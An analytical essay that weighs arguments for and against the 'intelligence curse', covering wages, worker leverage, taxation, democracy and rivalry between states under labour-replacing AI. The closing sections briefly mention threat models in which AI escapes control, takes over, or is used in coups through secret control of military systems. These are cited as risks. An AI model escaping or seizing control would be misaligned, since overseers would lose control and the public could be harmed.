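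Wages would fall more reliably if robots could fully replace people and also crowded them, leaving each worker with fewer natural resources. Trammell thinks crowding is a weak force at present because only a small share of output pays for natural resources. Investors could also depress wages by moving their money from tools that help people into production that needs no people. Trammell argues that the low level at which wages settle in one of Korinek and Suh's calculations depends on an arbitrary choice in their method.

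In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu (2025) place the limit in the physical world. They separate work that people can do remotely from work that requires physical presence. A better recipe, for example, still needs someone to cook it. In their baseline simulation, wages first rise as AI makes the economy more productive, then fall as workers crowd into physical jobs. If the stock of AI doubles every six months instead, wages rise throughout the period of automation and level off sometime after AI has taken over all the remote work. The baseline resembles what happened to horses, and it means that an early rise in wages would not prove Tabarrok right.

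### A good wage without leverage

Premise 2 is more plausible under these models than the argument about wages alone suggests. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, of which workers receive 50. AI then makes the economy a hundred times larger and cuts the labour share to 1%. Workers now receive 100 units, twice as much as before. But if the government taxes all income at the same rate, the share of its revenue that comes from workers falls from half to 1%, so it would lose very little if they went on strike. Restrepo makes the same point about people in general when he writes that today the economy would collapse if half of them stopped working, whereas in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

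Tabarrok's claim about the labour share challenges the intelligence curse more directly than his claim about comparative advantage does. Governments would still have a strong reason to invest in workers if they kept half of national income, but might not if workers kept their jobs without that share of income.

Workers would probably lose leverage unevenly. Restrepo expects large temporary premiums for workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do. A strike by these workers could do great damage until AI learned to do their work. During the transition, a shrinking number of people might have more bargaining power than ever while most had less.

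Drago and Laine also argue from leverage in their reply about teachers, saying that the state would have no incentive to fund the schools. This is a good answer to the claim that demand for human work protects public services, but a weaker one to Tabarrok, because parents with decent wages could pay for the school themselves. Kording and Marinescu would also count classroom teaching as physical work, which AI is slow to replace.

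In a footnote to the January post, Drago reported cutting a 1,500-word "takedown" of the comparative advantage argument for length and said the post was "coming soon". Drago does not seem to have published it. The authors' case on wages rests instead on the work of Barnett, Korinek and Suh. The missing rebuttal is a gap, but it matters less to their main claim than it first appears, because they could accept that every worker would have a job and still argue that rulers would no longer need them.

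A commenter on Trammell's post worried that even if wages rose, a small group of capital owners might gain control of the state. Trammell replied that most people would probably come to live on investments or redistribution, and that full automation might even reduce inequality. Heavy taxes may discourage a skilled surgeon from working, a problem that does not arise with robots. This removes an economic objection to sharing the wealth, but people would still need the power to insist on it, whether from elections or some other source.

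### How soon, and who goes first?

Forecasters disagree with Drago about the timing. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, when AI would outperform the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Drago was confident that AGI would arrive within twenty years, before either date. The panel's milestone is stricter than OpenAI's definition of AGI in some ways, but it omits most manual work, so labour-replacing AI could take longer still.

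The same panel may have been too cautious about the near future. Its median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person eight hours. By December 2026, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That doesn't establish an 80% success rate, but 2030 now looks late. Still, progress on software is weak evidence of how quickly employers in other fields will replace their staff.

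Payroll data can test Drago and Laine's prediction of pyramid replacement much sooner, because the process should start with entry-level hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied the payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

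Fortune (2026) reported that the gap has been widening by about half a percentage point a month, and that it remained when Brynjolfsson removed technology companies from the data and checked for the effects of remote work. A slump in technology hiring therefore probably does not explain all of it. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so something besides AI may have started the decline.

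The pattern still matches what Drago and Laine predicted for the first stage, before the Stanford researchers first reported the gap in August 2025. The same pattern would appear if AI did the routine work of beginners but made experienced staff more valuable, in which case replacement might not spread far above junior jobs. If pyramid replacement is under way, a gap should also open among workers in their thirties and forties as AI improves, but it had not done so by June 2026.

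## Would voters and governments let companies escape their control?

Premise 4 is that institutions follow their incentives in the long run. Even if most income goes to whoever owns AI, a government could still tax those owners and spend the money on everyone else, who in a democracy would have far more votes. Drago and Laine therefore have to explain why elected governments would stop doing this.

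In his January post, Drago expected AI companies to become such a large part of the world economy that they would hold "economic power that was previously exclusive to states". In 2025 the hosts of the Limitless Podcast asked both authors whether a company like OpenAI could replace nation states. The authors thought states would probably last a long time, much as the Catholic Church outlived its dominance of Europe. They added that a company that did become a state would face the same incentives as any other state and would not be a democracy by default.

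The curse could therefore take hold even if no company defied a government, because officials might keep full control over AI companies but stop using that control for the public's benefit. The critics answer the fear that companies will overpower governments much better than the fear that governments will lose interest in people.

### Could governments still tax and seize?

Few people on the EA Forum or Substack have answered the series directly by arguing that governments would keep AI companies in check. The clearest statement of this argument is Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a January 2025 reply to Laine's December essay. Alexander thinks a government could require AI systems to obey it over the companies that built them, or could control so many systems itself that nobody could overthrow it. Power might also be spread too widely for any group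 to gather enough for a coup. Elections would then matter as they do now. Voters may tolerate great fortunes while capitalism drives growth, but Alexander expects them to be less patient with "immortal unemployed plutocrats". He calls government intervention "pretty likely".

The taxes would not have to be very high. Alexander borrows the economist Thomas Piketty's condition that fortunes shrink relative to the economy when *r*, the return on capital after tax, is lower than *g*, the rate of growth. If both start at 20% a year, an annual tax of 5% on a fortune would cut its growth to 14%, and its share of the economy would fall by almost two-thirds over twenty years.

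*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, a 2026 essay that does not address Drago and Laine, argues that governments could seize the companies. The owners would have no army and do no necessary work, and their wealth would consist of legal titles that the state enforces. A government that seizes a company today risks that the people who run it will leave or stop trying. Obedient AI would keep working for whoever held the titles, so a government at war would have little reason not to seize the companies.

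This is a strong argument against rule by shareholders, provided that the AI obeys the government. Alexander suggests that officials check companies' documents on how their models should behave, to see whose orders the models should follow in a conflict. He thinks a polite letter from the White House could settle the matter now, and that doing so could have enormous consequences later.

Collecting taxes may be harder than seizing companies. A reader commenting on Transformer, an AI news site, points out that companies can shift profits to tax havens, and shareholders can avoid capital gains tax by borrowing against their shares instead of selling them. *How governments might respond to the economic upheaval*, a draft on the EA Forum, notes that rich countries rely heavily on taxing labour, so their revenue would come under pressure just as more people needed support.

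Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation in a very stable world could make inequality extreme. They say that unless the rich became unusually generous, essentially the only way to prevent this would be a highly progressive tax on capital, which would have to be global, so no single government could impose it. But *Dos Capital*, a reply to their essay, lists the assumptions behind the forecast, including two that a determined electorate could overturn: that societies will never redistribute much, and that they will respect property claims of any size forever.

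Rich companies may also gain influence over the governments that are supposed to tax them. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Robert Wiblin in a September 2025 interview that an AI company worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem". Ball compared the situation to South Korea's, where by his rough figures about 30 families own companies that account for 60% of the economy. South Korea is still a democracy, so concentrated wealth does not necessarily end elections. But its large companies need Korean workers, whereas companies built on labour-replacing AI would not need workers.

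### Does democracy need useful citizens?

Drago remarked that people in healthy democracies could vote their way out. This assumes that governments would still listen to voters whose work they did not need. A LessWrong commenter replied that democracy itself depends on large numbers of people being useful to the economy and the army, and that otherwise "the iceberg will flip". Another commenter expected the powerful to abandon one useless group after another, each time promising the remaining groups that they were safe.

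David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gave a fuller version of these brief comments in an August 2025 interview with Wiblin. He argues that Western states treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because educated people with political rights made for stronger armies and economies. He expects outside competition to force whichever party wins to disempower the population, and does not expect one party to seize power permanently. He notes that nobody held a referendum on building nuclear weapons. Voters might keep choosing candidates who promised to protect human control and find that none of them could do it.

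Protest might not help either. States can tolerate some disruption while most people have jobs to go to. If 30 or 40% of the population had nothing but free time, Duvenaud thinks a government would have to restrict protest to survive, and it would lose little because it would no longer need people to move around freely for work. People might also turn against each other, since if everyone lived on payments from a fixed fund, one group's gain would be another's loss. Duvenaud concedes that they would not have to compete in this way if the public could win a larger fund for everybody.

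Pensioners are a problem for this argument. They do little paid work and fight no wars, yet democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. Voting can evidently protect people whom the economy does not need. But today's workers may also support pensions because they expect to grow old themselves, and nobody knows how well voting would protect a population in which no one worked.

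A contributor to *In Defense of ASI Socialism*, an August 2026 discussion on the EA Forum, argues that redistribution should increase as society becomes richer. The contributor would set this up before artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives, because it would be hard to introduce afterward. This is good advice if Duvenaud is right about politics, though a government could later repeal any entitlement it created.

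### What if generosity became cheap?

A government with no use for people might still look after them if doing so cost very little. A commenter on the January post argued that AI would reduce both the cost of giving someone a good life and the benefit to the state of doing so, and that the cost might fall faster. A few powerful people who cared a little could then be enough to make sure people were looked after.

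Economic growth would make it easier to afford payments to everyone. Paying $20,000 a year to each of 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, would cost $6.8 trillion. That is about 23% of a $30 trillion economy but only 2.3% of an economy ten times larger. However, $20,000 might no longer buy a decent life if people had to compete with data centres for land and energy.

Another commenter disputed the claim that kindness is not why powerful actors care about people. The commenter argued that most legislators would not kill someone for $400, even if the victim neither paid taxes nor voted and nobody would find out. During the Covid pandemic, American governments closed many businesses that paid taxes, although most taxpayers would have survived the disease. The commenter doubted that the votes of elderly people explained the closures.

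Other readers replied that people find it much easier to cause harm at a distance. One pointed out that shoppers buy cheap T-shirts made by badly paid children, and that legislators routinely pass harmful laws without being troubled by it. Another cited the expanded child tax credit of 2021, which by the commenter's figures lifted 3.7 million American children out of poverty. Early payments cut the share of low-income households with children that went short of food by 7.5 percentage points, or a quarter. Congress let the programme lapse anyway, and child poverty rose sharply the next year.

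The tax credit is closer to what Drago and Laine fear, since they predict neglect more than killing. But it is also hard for their theory to explain, because children who eat properly are likely to become more productive workers, so a state that needed future taxpayers had a reason to keep paying. Congress ignored that incentive, just as governments ignored some of their financial interests during the pandemic. Both cases suggest that economic incentives predict policy rather poorly over a few years, but neither shows whether that holds over a century.

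Alexander has come to rely more on generosity. His January 2025 essay gave seven reasons besides government intervention for doubting that inequality would be permanent:

- AI might kill everyone.
- A benevolent AI might gradually even out wealth.
- Rich people might divide their fortunes among very large numbers of children.
- Settlers on other planets might live only among people as rich as themselves.
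- The largest gap might be between generations, because older people would have had centuries to invest.
- There might be little left worth buying.
- People might move into virtual worlds of their own design.

Alexander admitted that he could not prove any of these scenarios. Most of them concern inequality rather than whether anyone powerful would need ordinary people. Still, he took the danger seriously enough to urge scrutiny of OpenAI's plan to remove the cap that limited investors' profits to 100 times their investment.

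Alexander was more dismissive in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (January 2026). He described futures in which oligarchs take everything as a "tiny shoreline" between total annihilation and endless plenty. Even there, he wrote, people would be fine, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, which might one day provide everyone with a moon. Alexander was now relying on a voluntary gift, rather than on a tax that voters could impose, which had been his most plausible safeguard in 2025.

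His readers disagreed about how safe that would be. One noted that 236 billionaires had signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to donate at least half their wealth, and suggested that a single generous donor might be enough. A reader who had worked with charities replied that donors can solve narrow problems but do not raise living standards across a whole country. Another worried that governments could halve the payments of people with the wrong political views, who would have no jobs and so could not strike in protest. The last objection is closest to the intelligence curse because it would apply however rich society became.

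### Would rival states punish generosity?

Drago and Laine argue that competition between states would make generosity hard to sustain. On the Limitless Podcast, they gave the example of a kind ruler in 1500 who paid for everyone's health care and then lost a war to a neighbour that had spent its money on its army. A state that paid a basic income might likewise fall behind its rivals.

How far behind a state falls depends on how much its people receive. Suppose two states have $300 trillion economies that grow 30% a year, and one pays its citizens $6.8 trillion a year. Suppose also that every 1% of output it pays out leaves its economy 1% smaller at the end of the year. This second assumption is harsh, since people would spend the money and some would return to the economy.

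| What citizens receive | How much smaller the generous state's economy would be |
|---|---|
| The same $6.8 trillion every year | About 10% in the long run |
| A constant 2.3% of output | 21% after ten years, 50% after thirty |

Paying people a fixed income soon becomes trivial in a fast-growing economy, while paying them a constant share remains a burden. Slower growth would make the fixed income more expensive too. On these assumptions, competition would let a government keep its people comfortable but discourage it from giving them a lasting stake in the new wealth.

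The authors do not consider comfort enough. They said on the podcast that people who produced none of society's wealth would have only political power to protect them, which they consider much less stable. They mentioned China, where hundreds of millions of people escaped poverty without gaining much political freedom. But people there kept getting better off for decades, so the example supports the authors' worry about power more than their claim that comfort without power would not last. The Chinese state also needed those people's work throughout.

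### Bronze, iron and the plough

The historical evidence for premise 4 comes mainly from the historian Ian Morris and from MacInnes and colleagues. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Morris argues that technological revolutions change how societies are organised and what their members value. Almost all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal, unlike the foragers before them. Industrial states came to need educated workers, prosperous consumers, and enough freedom for scientists and entrepreneurs.

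Drago and Laine add in a footnote that societies that farmed with hoes were mostly less patriarchal than those that used ploughs, because ploughing favoured people with more upper-body strength. This comparison is more useful than a broad one between farmers and foragers, because these societies all farmed but faced different incentives. They may still have differed in other ways that mattered.

MacInnes and colleagues add that a new technology might let people build a better society than any before it and still leave them worse off, because it would also make possible a harsher society that would defeat the better one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Duvenaud co-wrote, quotes them as saying that "what is effective becomes mandatory". It also cites Dafoe's 2015 argument that competition limits what happens overall even if everyone remains free to make uncompetitive choices for a time.

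Drago and Laine's examples of bronze chariots and iron infantry support the idea that the cost of weapons affects who holds power. They also say the historical record shows economic inequality falling after iron spread. But scholars who already know how a period ended can usually find an incentive that explains it, and neither example shows how many societies resisted the pressure. The penalty for falling behind may also be milder now. Denmark and the United States spend very different shares of their income on welfare, and neither has forced the other to change. A rich country with nuclear weapons or strong allies could probably survive having an economy 10% smaller than a rival's.

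It is also unclear whether AI will resemble bronze or iron. AI should concentrate power, as bronze did, if the best systems remain so expensive that only a few companies and states can build them, but it might spread power more widely if good systems become cheap enough for almost anyone to run. Ball told Wiblin that he originally defended open-source AI because it might spread power in this way, though he is willing to consider that this defense might turn out to be a mistake. Even if most people had AI, they would matter less than iron-age infantry did if states did not need their help to fight.

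### Would another danger come first?

Some critics think faster dangers will determine who rules before these pressures have much effect. The commenter on the April series who called economic effects weak and slow thought people were more likely to lose control through AI-assisted coups, propaganda and lobbying, which might need quite different policies. Another commenter argued that AI able to run the whole economy could also make chemical or biological weapons, and expected companies racing towards superintelligence to build systems they could not control. *On Owning Galaxies* criticises people who expect AI shares to buy them moons and galaxies, because property rights might not survive once such systems arrive.

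Laine replied that coups and lobbying become much easier as people lose their economic role. He conceded that propaganda is a large and separate problem, which the series mentions only in passing. He agreed that the intelligence curse would never happen if uncontrollable AI killed everyone in 2027, but wrote that if AI did not, humanity would have been foolish to leave the other dangers to chance.

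The point about coups has some historical support. In March 1920 a general strike helped defeat the Kapp Putsch, an attempted coup in Germany, within days. If AI had been doing the work of the factories, offices and army, the plotters could have ignored the strike. But this applies only to a coup after AI has replaced much of the workforce. An earlier coup, while most people still had jobs, might depend on secret control of military AI. Preserving people's economic role would do little to stop it, but clear rules about whose orders those systems obey might help.

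Duvenaud expects the dangers to overlap. In the future he considers most likely, people gradually lose some of their influence, and then either AI escapes control or someone or something takes over much faster. He told Wiblin that research on keeping AI under control still receives far too little investment. He thinks work on gradual disempowerment is even more neglected, but much harder to make progress on.
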